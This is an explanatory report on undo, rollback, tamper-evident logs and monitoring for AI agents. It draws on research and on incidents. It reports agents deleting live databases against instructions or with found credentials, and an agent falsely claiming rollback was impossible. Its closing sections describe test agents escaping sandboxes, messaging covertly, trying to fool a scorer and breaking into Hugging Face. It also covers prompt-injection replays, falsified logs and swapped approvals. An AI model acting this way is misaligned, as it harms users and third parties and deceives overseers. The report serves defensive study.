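An agent that repairs cloud services can't checkpoint the whole internet, but it can track its own changes. In *STRATUS*, Chen et al. (2025) built a team of agents that detect, diagnose and try to fix faults, with a separate agent to undo failed fixes. Kang and colleagues describe each attempted fix as a transaction with a checkpoint. The undo agent keeps a stack of the actions taken and reverses the latest first. The order matters because if an agent has moved a settings file and then edited it, the undo agent has to find the file in its new place and reverse the edit before moving it back.

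Chen et al. tested a team of AI agents that repairs cloud faults. If a fix makes a fault more severe, as measured by a single number, an undo agent reverses it, so the team can try a risky repair without ending up worse off than it began. On AIOpsLab and ITBench, two sets of cloud faults for testing such agents, the team's success rate was at least 1.5 times that of earlier repair agents. The tests compared whole systems, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from undo.

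The protection also depends on what the severity number measures. If it counts alarms, a fix that silences them by deleting customer data will look like an improvement, and the undo agent will not reverse it. There is also little evidence from live services. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey of reliability research, found that the evidence for rollback and similar practices in agent applications comes mainly from code repositories and test set-ups.

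### Looking for a way back first

Kang and colleagues built software that blocks a change if its table of inverse actions lists no good enough way to reverse the change from the current state. They tested it on τ²-bench, in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Six models each made 150 attempts per business with the check and 150 without it.

The check raised the average score in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. It helped most with weaker models at the airline, where Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 0.29 to 0.47. At the shop, it cut the score of the stronger gpt-oss-120B from 0.46 to 0.21. There it most often blocked returns of delivered goods, which customers may legitimately request.

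Another result casts doubt on the value of searching for inverses. A version that accepted only exact inverses refused nearly every change in the airline test, because the airline's table contained none. It still raised the score by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. Refusing changes may help a weak model simply because the model attempts so many bad ones. The researchers also never carried out the inverse actions, so they don't know how many would have worked.

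A gentler check asks a person about an action instead of refusing it. *Can You Undo It?* also replayed 949 recorded runs in which someone had planted hostile instructions for the agent to find. The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and in 29 of those the researchers could trace the success to a particular action. A simple rule that asks before the agent changes anything would have paused at 18 of those 29 actions. The paper's guard would have paused at all 29, but it would also have added 9 extra pauses in 1,209 harmless runs.

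All 11 additional catches depend on how the guard treats visits to web pages. The simple rule allows them because fetching a page looks like reading, but an agent can put confidential text in the address it requests. Once the agent has read something, the guard therefore counts a web visit as a way of sending data out, unless the address is on an approved list. If it treats web visits as ordinary reading, it catches only 18, the same number as the simple rule. Counting web visits this way is sensible, but the score of 29 out of 29 depends on that one assumption and comes from a small set of attacks. A pause also only gives a person the chance to refuse, and the replay can't show how often someone would have done so.

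### When a colleague has changed the file since

Restoring an old value can erase a colleague's later work, as with the wholesaler's stock count. *Can You Undo It?* tested this with an agent's edit to a text file. It combined four versions of the file, four situations and three ways of undoing the edit, for a total of 48 cases. The results were the same for all four versions.

| Situation | Restore the saved file | Restore only if nobody has edited it since | Merge the versions |
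| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No later edit | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| Colleague edited another paragraph | Colleague's work lost | Undo postponed | Agent's edit removed, colleague's kept |
| Colleague edited the same line | Colleague's work lost | Undo postponed | Undo postponed |
| No saved copy available | Agent's edit not allowed | Agent's edit not allowed | Agent's edit not allowed |

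Whenever a saved copy existed, restoring it returned the file exactly to its original state. A test that only compared the file with the original would have passed every restoration, including the eight that erased a colleague's work.

Git's built-in way to take back a saved version usually worked. But when the agent had saved while merging two lines of work, the documented reset restored the files but lost Git's record that a merge was under way. If a colleague had saved another version after the agent's, "go back one version" removed the colleague's version from the main history and left the agent's in place. Checking which version was newest prevented this by postponing the undo.

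The databases had similar problems. The leftover internal table from the last section is harmless because it is empty. Undo does more damage if a colleague has added a row to a table the agent created. Deleting the table then also deletes the colleague's row, yet the database looks exactly as it did before the agent acted. For changes to existing records, the researchers saved the old values and restored each one only if the record still contained what the agent had written, which protected later changes by other people.

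That method would nearly solve the wholesaler's problem. The employee could reopen each account only if its status was still "closed", so any account that a colleague had since marked "suspended" would stay suspended. But if a colleague had meanwhile decided to close an account, he would have found it already closed and changed nothing, so the employee would still reopen it. To prevent this, the database would need to record the colleague's decision separately, for example in a field for who had confirmed the status.

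These experiments used small invented files and databases, usually with two versions per situation, and the later edits never happened at the same moment as the undo. They show that particular recovery methods can fail, but they don't measure how often this happens at real companies. The outcome can also depend on seemingly trivial details. When the researchers closed a browser tab with an unsaved draft in a plain text box, reopening the tab restored the draft in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. A draft in a text box with formatting was lost in all three browsers.

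### Paying twice

An agent restored from a checkpoint may repeat actions it took after that checkpoint because it no longer has a record of them, as with the second email to customer 1182. If one of those actions was paying a supplier's £10,000 invoice, the agent may pay it again.

The rewind software reuses the logged results of earlier calls instead of making the calls again. This prevents a repeat of any payment made before the checkpoint, but a payment made after it is safe only if the agent mentions it in its note. *ACRFence* (2026) instead proposes recording every irreversible call outside the agent, where a rollback doesn't affect the record. After a restore, a language model compares each new call with the recorded ones. If the agent tries to make the same payment again, it gets the original reply and no money moves. If the amount or recipient has changed, the software blocks the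 payment until the agent explicitly starts a new branch of work.

This protects against deliberate abuse as well as accidents. An attacker who can trigger a restore might use it to make the agent repeat an action. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) describes a related attack called "authority resurrection", in which the restored agent gets back authority it should no longer have. The agent could then reuse the approval for one payment to make a second.

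Agents can make the same mistake without any rollback if a payment goes through but its confirmation gets lost. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) simulated this in 12 kinds of office work, including payments, messages and database changes. It ran each task twice, once normally and once with a lost confirmation. Two small Llama models completed 84% of the tasks normally. When a confirmation was lost, they recovered in only 47% of the cases they could otherwise handle.

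The simplest recovery method, in which the harness repeats a failed call up to three times, duplicated an action in 53% of trials. With two newer models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, it did so in 58%. Better models did not help, partly because the harness was following a fixed rule. Rates also varied widely between services. In the five of 12 kinds of work where nothing on the receiving end prevented a repeat, the Llama models duplicated the action in all 400 trials.

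The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a label that the agent's software attaches to each request. If a service receives the same label twice, it ignores the second request and sends back the first reply. Only 3 of the 12 services originally supported these labels, so attaching them to every request reduced duplicates from 53% to just 45% for the Llama models. When Sah and colleagues added support to all 12 and tested the newer models again, the duplicates disappeared, and the agents recovered in 97% of the cases they could otherwise handle. A real company can't add this support to its bank's or suppliers' software, so it depends on them to add it.

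In this test, the software computed the labels from the task and the details of the request, so it counted two identical requests within a task as one. If the wholesaler owes a supplier two separate payments of £500, the second may never go out.

When a task failed halfway, agents that relied on repeating or labelling never recovered in any of four kinds of multi-step work. Checking the current state before trying again raised the recovery rate to 26%, but all the successes were in one kind of work. In another, an interrupted operation had left a lock file behind, and the agent couldn't continue because nothing removed it.

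### Rolling back the AI itself

Restoring the database won't stop the agent from repeating a mistake if it has stored a false idea in its long-term memory. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) saves a copy of the agent's entire memory every time it changes. The user can ask in ordinary words to return the memory to its state before a certain event. The software searches short descriptions of what changed in each copy and restores the copy that best matches the request.

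Restoring a copy is easier than choosing the right one. The software chose correctly only 20.5% of the time on a test built from long conversations, and either 33.4% or 39.4% of the time on a second test (Su and colleagues give both figures). A wrong choice can be serious because the software deletes all copies later than the one it restores. A user who knows the number of the right copy can skip the software's search.

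Even with these errors, restoring memory worked better than the alternatives. After a rollback, Llama 3.1 8B scored 36.1% on questions about the earlier state, compared with 28.9% for the best method that didn't use rollback. When the model was told to roll back but its memory was left unchanged, it scored 2.3%. This suggests that simply telling an agent to forget something is unlikely to work well.

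*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, calls rollback "the rarest capability". It found far more research on storing and finding information than on correcting or removing it. It also describes forgetting in these systems as a change to what the agent retrieves rather than erasure. A deleted record can survive in a summary the agent made from it. The survey covers research papers, so commercial products may do better or worse.

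A developer can also return a whole model to its earlier weights. OpenAI did this after an update released on 24 and 25 April 2025 made GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, excessively flattering. By its own account, it changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April as a quick remedy, then began restoring the previous version on 28 April, which took about a day. OpenAI could do this because it still had the old weights and ran the model on its own servers. The rollback did not undo anything users had already done in response to the flattery.

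Going back to earlier weights removes everything the model has learned since. A developer who wants to remove one thing, such as a person's private details, can train the model again without it, but this is very expensive for a large model. The cheaper option, which researchers call unlearning, is to adjust the existing weights until the model no longer gives the information. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger tested several unlearning methods in 2024. They made models unlearn a set of facts, then retrained them on some of those facts. The models regained 88% of their original accuracy on the rest, so most of the information must still have been in the weights. Newer methods may remove more, but a model's failure to answer is poor evidence that the information is gone.

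### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to make no further changes, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. The agent then told him that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway, and it restored the data. If he had believed the agent, he might have lost the records even though they were recoverable. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would separate the databases that agents use for development from live ones.

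In April 2026, PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, lost both its live data and its backups while using the coding tool Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6. According to its founder, Jer Crane, the agent ran into a problem with its login details, found an access key in an unrelated file, and used it to delete the company's storage at its hosting provider, Railway, with a single command that took nine seconds. The backups were lost because Railway kept them in the same storage. The newest other copy PocketOS could find was three months old, but Railway later recovered the data.

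If the agent had damaged only PocketOS's database, Crane could have restored it from backups without help. But the key that allowed the agent to delete the data also allowed it to delete the backups. A company that relies on undo needs at least one backup that can't be deleted with any key the agent can access.

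## Can a log of an agent's actions be complete and true?

The employee who has to reopen 400 accounts finds them by reading the agent's log. If the log lists only 380 of the closures, he will leave 20 customers locked out, and he won't be able to tell from the log that any are missing. If it contains a false entry, such as an approval that nobody gave, he will look for the cause of the closures in the wrong place.

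Engineers have good methods for showing that a log has integrity, meaning that nobody has changed it since the harness wrote it. But a log with perfect integrity can still be incomplete (missing entries for relevant actions) or untrue.

### What a hash chain protects

A hash function turns any piece of data into a short fingerprint. The same data always gives the same fingerprint, and nobody can in practice find different data that gives the same one. In a hash chain, each log entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it:

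fingerprint of entry i = H(contents of entry i, fingerprint of entry i − 1)

Here is a chain of three entries from the wholesaler's agent. The fingerprints are invented, and real ones are much longer.

| Entry | Action | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Closed account 1182 | none | 4f2 |
| 2 | Emailed customer 1182 | 4f2 | a91 |
| 3 | Closed account 1183 | a91 | 6d0 |

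If someone changes entry 2 to "Emailed customer 1190", its fingerprint is no longer a91. Entry 3 still contains a91, so anyone who recomputes the chain will find the mismatch. To hide the edit, the forger has to rewrite entry 3 as well, which changes the last fingerprint, 6d0.

Signatures make a log harder to forge. The harness signs each entry with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. A forger without the secret key can't produce valid entries, but the harness has the key, so it could rewrite the whole log and sign it again. To catch this, an outside party such as an auditor regularly receives and keeps the latest fingerprint. Engineers call this an anchor or a checkpoint, which is unrelated to the saved states used for undo. If the auditor has 6d0 on file, a rewritten log with a different last fingerprint will not match.

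Suppose that after entry 2 the agent also emailed a customer's contract to a competitor, but the harness never logged it. Entry 3 would still follow entry 2, contain a91 and have the fingerprint 6d0.

| What happened | Links match | Signatures valid | Last fingerprint matches the anchor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Someone without the key edits entry 2 | No | No | Yes |
| The harness rewrites entries 2 and 3 and signs them again | Yes | Yes | No |
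| The harness deletes entry 3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| The harness never logs the email to the competitor | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, measured what each layer of protection adds by tampering with a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions. A hash chain alone exposed edits and deletions at nine of them but missed those at the last entry, because there was no later entry to check it against. Storing a combined fingerprint for every batch of 100 entries exposed those too. Neither method exposed a fork, in which an operator keeps two consistent versions of the log and shows them to different auditors. The auditors needed an outside anchor to detect that.

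An anchor protects only the log entries made before it. If the agent acts once a second and the recorder anchors every 100 entries, someone who takes over the machine can rewrite up to the last 100 seconds of the log and write whatever they like from then on. Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude completeness from their goals because the recorder cannot log an action that never reaches it.

Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) report in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* that most agents keep a plain log file that tools and add-ons can overwrite. Their log-tampering attack succeeded on three of the four agents they tested.

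### Why a verified log cannot support a claim

Companies make claims such as "a person approves every external email". Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that nobody can check such a claim until it names the policy, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it, who writes those records, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The verdict can be that the records support the claim, that they contradict it, or that the claim is undecidable. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic logging, but it does not specify which records would settle a given claim.

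Zhao then asks when an auditor can reach the verdict "supported", using a model with three assumptions:

1. The audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own log and may sign it. It may leave out an action, but it never invents one.
2. An independent writer, such as a mail gateway that another team runs, accurately records whatever passes through it. The audited party can't alter or forge these records.
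3. The auditor's rule is sound, meaning that it never gives a wrong verdict. It returns "supported" only if the claim is true and "contradicted" only if the claim is false, and otherwise it returns "undecidable".

By the central lemma, a sound rule must return "undecidable" if two possible histories leave the auditor with exactly the same records but the claim is true in one and false in the other. The rule bases its verdict on the records, so it must give the same verdict in both histories, and either "supported" or "contradicted" would be wrong in one of them.

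Suppose the wholesaler's log lists 150 emails, all approved by a person. The log would be the same if the agent had also sent a 151st email without approval and the harness had not logged it. An auditor who has only the log can't tell these two histories apart, so under a sound rule the auditor can't declare the claim supported. The same is true whenever the agent could have taken a forbidden action without changing any independent record. Signatures, hash chains and anchors don't help, because they are also identical in both histories.

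Disproving the claim takes much less evidence. If the gateway recorded one email from the agent, and a complete record of approvals has no approval for it, the claim is false however well the agent behaved otherwise. Schneider's halting monitors rely on the same asymmetry, since a single bad step violates a safety property.

The proof depends heavily on the requirement that the rule never be wrong. Auditors of company accounts check samples and accept a small risk of error, an approach Zhao leaves aside. An auditor could pick 300 emails at random from the gateway's record and look for each one in the agent's log. If 1% of the emails were missing from the log, the auditor would find all 300 only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049), so finding them all is good evidence that less than 1% are missing. The auditor has to draw the sample from the gateway's record because a sample from the agent's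 own log can't include an email missing from that log.

The assumption that the audited party never invents an action is generous. If it could invent actions, even more histories would fit the same log, so a claim would be harder to support. An auditor could then contradict a claim using only the independent records.

### Three emails in the log, four at the gateway

Zhao illustrates the argument with an invented case. A firm's agent summarises documents and emails them. Before it sends an attachment outside the firm, a person must approve the recipient and the attachment's fingerprint. The agent keeps a log, an authorisation server stores the approvals, and the mail gateway records deliveries. The firm claims that the agent followed this policy for every attachment it emailed outside the firm in March.

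All three records agree for one email. The server recorded the approval at 10:02:11, and the gateway delivered the same attachment to the same recipient at 10:02:15.

Another email went to a press address after a confirmation in the agent's chat window. The gateway recorded the delivery, but the server has no record of an approval. If the server's record is complete, this one email contradicts the claim for the whole of March. The confirmation is not enough to establish approval, because it shows only that the agent's own interface logged a confirmation under somebody's account.

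For a different email, the firm lost the server's records for that hour in a storage migration. The auditor can't tell whether an approval existed, so they have to answer "undecidable" and report the lost records as a separate problem. Missing details can have the same effect as missing records. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove that if a log omits a field that a rule depends on, nobody can check the rule from that log, however many events it contains. For example, if an entry shows that the agent queried a customer database but leaves out the query, nobody can reconstruct from the log what the agent looked up.

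Finally, the agent's log lists three emails with attachments, and its signatures and hash chain are valid. The gateway, however, recorded four such emails from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that the harness doesn't log, the harness may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The server has no approval for this email either, but the verdict is still "undecidable" because the policy covers only emails that the agent sent. The gateway's record revealed an email that no check of the log could have found. To show who sent it, the record would also have needed to identify the program that connected to the gateway.

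The policy requires the attachment's fingerprint because an approval does little good if the agent can change what the person approved. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, built a system in which one program approves an agent's actions and another carries them out. The first version tied each approval to a description of the action, so an agent could get a file approved, swap its contents and have the new version run. In two of seven tests of this kind, the altered file deleted a decoy file. After Jing tied the approval to the file's fingerprint, none of the seven altered files ran.

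### What readers notice in a falsified log

Zhao's case is invented, but other researchers have tested the same problem on working agents. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) first looked at what sixteen agent frameworks record. In all sixteen, only the harness wrote the record. Three kept an append-only log, which the software can add to but not change, and the other thirteen did not. An AI model made these judgements from the source code. A second model, from another company, gave the same judgement on fifteen of the sixteen and partial credit to the last. Neither model found a framework whose log an outsider could check without trusting the software.

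The researchers then added a hash chain to aider, a coding agent, and made its harness falsify the log during the run. The harness left out a reply from the model in 14 runs and added a false statement that every test had passed in another 14. The hash chain was valid in all 28 runs, so it flagged none of the faults, while a log kept outside the harness exposed all of them.

Harnesses also omit things without anyone tampering with them. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, refuses any reply that contains several tool calls and asks the model for a single call. It saves neither the reply nor its refusal. When Dai and colleagues ran it with GPT-5.5, 37 of 412 tool calls were missing from the logs, affecting 19 of 28 runs. Nearly all of them were calls that the harness had refused to carry out, so the logs mostly lacked attempts that had no effect. That is less serious than a missing email,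 but it matters to anyone who wants to know what a model tried to do.

In the main study, five harnesses ran fourteen programming tasks, eight based on real incidents and six from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. Three AI models from different companies then read the logs. They identified the underlying fault in 74% to 91% of runs, compared with at most 17% when they had only the finished code. An agent's own log is therefore very useful for diagnosis if it is true.

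The researchers removed, added or changed one entry (for example, from a failed test to a passed one) in each of 115 logs to find out whether readers could tell. The models and a panel of people read the altered logs and the originals separately.

| Reader | Altered logs it called altered | Unaltered logs it called altered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
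| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People, majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Claude performed best, though it flagged only about half of the falsified logs. Gemini flagged more of them, but it also flagged two in five of the genuine logs. Claude wrongly flagged 5% of genuine logs, and even that rate is a problem if falsified logs are rare. If 10 logs in every 1,000 were falsified, Claude would flag about 54 logs and only about 5 of those would be falsified, so about ten of every eleven warnings would be false alarms.

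The researchers made these alterations carefully enough that a strong model couldn't reliably pick out the altered copy when shown both versions side by side. Clumsier alterations would presumably be easier to spot. But missing entries were hard to notice even when the researchers asked Claude and DeepSeek directly whether a log was faithful. Of the 14 aider logs with a missing reply, Claude called 7 unfaithful and DeepSeek 8. Claude also called 5 of 13 honest logs unfaithful, and DeepSeek 11 of 14, so neither model could reliably tell incomplete logs from honest ones.

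### What a second writer needs

A second writer, outside the agent and its harness, keeps its own record of the same actions. Dai and colleagues put theirs at two points that a harness can't avoid, its exchanges with the model and its actions on the computer. A simple program then compares this record, which they call a ledger, with the harness's log. Anything only in the ledger is an omission from the log, and anything only in the log is an invention or a change.

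On 115 altered logs from runs with a different model, the comparison found 109 of the alterations. The false alarms are harder to judge, because the researchers wrote some of the exceptions for harmless differences after seeing these logs. The comparison flagged 1 of the 115 unaltered logs with the full list of exceptions, but would have flagged 37 with only the earlier ones. To avoid this problem, the researchers ran another test with a third company's model and fixed every rule in advance. The comparison then found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. It correctly reported omissions in 15 of those 84, where SWE-agent had dropped the calls.

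This works only if the agent can't get around the second writer. Dai and colleagues ran these 84 tests on a closed network whose only exit was the program that keeps the ledger, and no connection got out any other way. The wholesaler could similarly let the agent send email only through its mail gateway. But an agent with a browser could use a webmail site, so the company would also have to block those sites or record the browser's traffic. The gateway doesn't record changes to the customer database either, so the database needs its own log that the agent can't write to.

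The second writer also has to record effects, not just messages. In another experiment, the harness changed a failed test result to a passed one before either the model or the log received it, so the record of the exchanges with the model contained the false result. But the ledger also held the exit code, a number that a program returns when it ends to show whether it failed. The exit codes revealed the change in all 11 runs where it occurred, with no false alarms in 14 unaltered runs. If the wholesaler's harness falsely reported to the model that an account was still open, the database's own log would show that it was closed.

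The log and the gateway's record need a shared identifier for each action. Without one, an auditor who finds 150 near-identical notices in the log and 151 at the gateway can't tell which one is missing. Dai and colleagues matched entries by their text instead. To test this, they gave an AI model the rules of the comparison and had it try to slip one false entry into each of 100 logs. The comparison caught all 65 entries with newly written text but missed all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence. A stricter version that counts each genuine sentence only once stopped all 50 attempts in the second round, but it also flagged 2 of 21 unaltered logs from one of the harnesses.

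Different people should administer the two records, with different passwords. In the first version of the experiment, the harness and the ledger shared a database login, so a harness could have written entries in the ledger's name. None did, and the researchers later separated the logins. Even with separate logins, a company that controls both records can rewrite both. To check for such rewriting, Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's copies of all 708 model calls in the 84 runs, and every copy matched the ledger exactly. This check isn't always fully available, because for two other harnesses the provider returned copies of only 72% and 74% of the calls.

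If the harness and the gateway each missed 1% of emails independently, only about one email in 10,000 would be missing from both records. But their failures may have the same cause. For example, if the agent leaves a script running that sends email through an outside service, neither will record that email.

### What it costs

A gateway that checks each tool call and writes a signed, hash-chained record adds little delay compared with the time a model takes to respond. Nian and colleagues report a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, while a model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond. Very little of the delay comes from the cryptography. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' tests, a protected entry took about 48 microseconds to write, compared with 20 for a plain one.

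It is harder to keep a record complete when several programs write to it at once. In Jing's tests, the ledger was complete when programs wrote one at a time, but entries disappeared without any error message when they wrote simultaneously.

| Programs writing at once | Entries lost at first | Entries lost after the fix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 9.66% | 0% |
| 4 | 21.93% | 0% |
| 8 | 31.32% | 0% |

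The fix was a lock that makes the programs take turns, and a command that forces each entry onto the disk. These made each write take about 4.5 times as long. Nobody had attacked the ledger, so a company with several agents could lose almost a third of its entries through ordinary use. The software that read the ledger also skipped damaged lines without reporting them, so Jing recommends counting them separately.

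Long ledgers are also slower to search, which matters if a program has to look up an approval before each action. In a ledger of 50,000 lines, finding the newest entry took about 164 milliseconds and finding the oldest took 676. When Jing changed the software to search from the end, finding the newest entry took 0.83 milliseconds and finding the oldest took 228.

Storing text costs little. A protected entry in Bindschaedler and colleagues' tests took up 512 bytes instead of 272, so a million actions would need about 512 megabytes instead of 272. Dai and colleagues' ledger had to hold 1.08 times as much data as the logs it checked. It took up 2.78 times as much space because two harnesses rewrote their whole log at every step and the ledger kept each version. Anchoring can also cost money. Bindschaedler and colleagues publish their anchors on a blockchain, a public record that no single party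 controls, and estimate that this costs $2.30 per 100,000 actions on a cheap network and $6,885 on the main Ethereum network.

The loss of privacy is harder to measure. A full second record is another copy of the customers' emails and contracts, and more people can read it. Zhao recommends keeping only the fields that the auditor's rule requires. A gateway can store the fingerprint of an attachment instead of the attachment. This works well for a long contract but badly for an email address, because anyone with a list of likely addresses can compute their fingerprints and look for a match.

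Bindschaedler and colleagues instead encrypt the contents of each entry with its own key. A company under investigation can then hand over the keys to three entries and keep the other 997 private. This works only if the investigators accept those three, because a court that obtains the key for a whole batch can read everything in it. The company can also destroy the batch's key, for example if a customer wants her data deleted. The hash chain remains valid and still shows that the agent sent an email at 10:42, but nobody can find out what the email said.

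## Does anyone read the logs in time?

Even if a check against the mail gateway showed that the agent's log was complete, the wholesaler could still send 150 wrong emails because nobody opened the log until the next morning.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had transcripts of most of what the agents did, including their reasoning, and some of its staff had seen signs of trouble weeks earlier. But OpenAI didn't find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, nine days after the break-in began.

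### Six weeks of warnings

OpenAI trains and tests agents in sandboxes, closed environments with little or no internet access. Agents in different sandboxes installed software from the same internal package store, Artifactory. According to an OpenAI technical report, an agent that couldn't get a file left a note there on 12 May, asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the store as a message board. By 26 May, agents had also used a flaw in the store to reach the internet.

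People at OpenAI noticed some of this.

| Date | What they saw | What they did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 26 May (approximately) | An internal team observed an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet | OpenAI's report mentions no response |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about scanning of the internal network | Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test, and on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
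| 5 July | After the store crashed under the agents' traffic, responders found that an intruder had administrator rights | OpenAI took the store offline, rebuilt it and blocked the flaw |

The June alert is the most instructive. The record was good enough for the responders to work out that agents were using the store both as a message board and as a route to other machines, but they let the test continue. One plausible reason is that a cybersecurity test is supposed to produce hacking, so an alert about hacking can look like a sign that the test is working as intended.

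One team had seen the message board in May and responders had described it in June, but on 5 and 6 July the leaders responsible for incident response were still unaware of it or of what it meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) sums this up as a failure both to notice warnings and to act on them.

OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again shortly after midnight on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt store came online.

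### The attack

The test was ExploitGym, in which an agent must attack a program through a specific weakness and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no model had solved, and some of those are probably impossible.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did next. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and on 8 July one of them started a new message board in the package store. "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board", another agent wrote in its reasoning. Within three hours of the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

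Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without attacking anything. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained the wrong way. So they spent most of their effort on fooling this scorer, and hoped Hugging Face held clues about how it worked.

On 10 July, an agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and shared them on the board. At 04:38 UTC on 11 July, a dataset that an agent had uploaded caused one of Hugging Face's servers to reveal internal credentials, and at 16:07 an agent ran its first command there. Less than 13 hours later, the agents had administrator access to several groups of servers. About 700 agents took part, and they copied private data and four private code repositories.

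The agents did not need to do any of this, even to cheat. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI's version of the test did not check transcripts, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped running at the same moment. All eleven agents that the investigators' software ranked as the main coordinators were gone by early that morning. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process killed them but could not identify it. OpenAI did not yet know about the attack, so presumably nobody stopped the agents in response to it. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

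### Who noticed, and from which records

Hugging Face detected the attack with the help of AI. A language model sorts the company's security signals, and a combination of those signals exposed the intrusion, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). By the time it published the disclosure on 16 July, the company had used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 logged events in hours, work that it says would usually take days.

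Hugging Face first tried commercial models for this analysis, but their safety filters blocked the logs because the logs were full of real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own servers. A company that plans to have AI read its logs in an emergency should therefore check beforehand that the model will process them.

The later reconstruction covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a passage saying that Hugging Face recovered them from logs on a code sandbox the agents had used. Much of what Hugging Face knows about the attack therefore comes from the attackers' own logs.

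Hugging Face couldn't tell from those logs whose agents they were, and on 16 July it still did not know which model had powered the agents. OpenAI had transcripts that could have shown this, but it had not connected them with the attack. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's security tool raised an alert about unusual activity involving internal accounts. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and began stopping the test at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to the same security tool.

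The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI learned that it was responsible. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's package store in its own investigation. It took both companies' records to identify the attacker.

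After OpenAI found the source of the attack, it still had to shut down the systems involved. On 20 July, it blocked the test, disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. On 23 July, it reported that it had shut down everything running on the internal model family behind most of the attack. On 29 July, it found and shut down one more version.

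Forlini (2026) concludes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate because it never alerted the researchers running the test. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. But almost everything known about who saw what inside OpenAI comes from the company itself. Its agreement with Wijk and colleagues excluded its safeguards and its handling of the incident from their investigation.

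OpenAI was slower still in another case. Its agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people, on 18 June. OpenAI discovered this in August and notified the government on 10 September, 84 days after the access and at least ten days after the discovery. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI passed on what it had found the same day. An organisation can't replace stolen credentials or warn the people affected until it knows about a break-in, so a delay between reading a log and telling the victim also adds to the damage.

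### What three investigators could read in six days

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which tests the abilities and risks of AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI gave them a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove confidential material from the published report, and the investigators state that they noted any other removal that was important to their conclusions.

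Many transcripts ran to several million tokens. If the average was 3 million, or roughly 2.25 million words, someone who reads 250 words a minute would need 150 hours for one transcript. Reading all 1,300 would take about 195,000 hours, or nearly 100 years of full-time work.

The investigators therefore had AI agents do most of the reading, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. One agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, which made their work hard to check.

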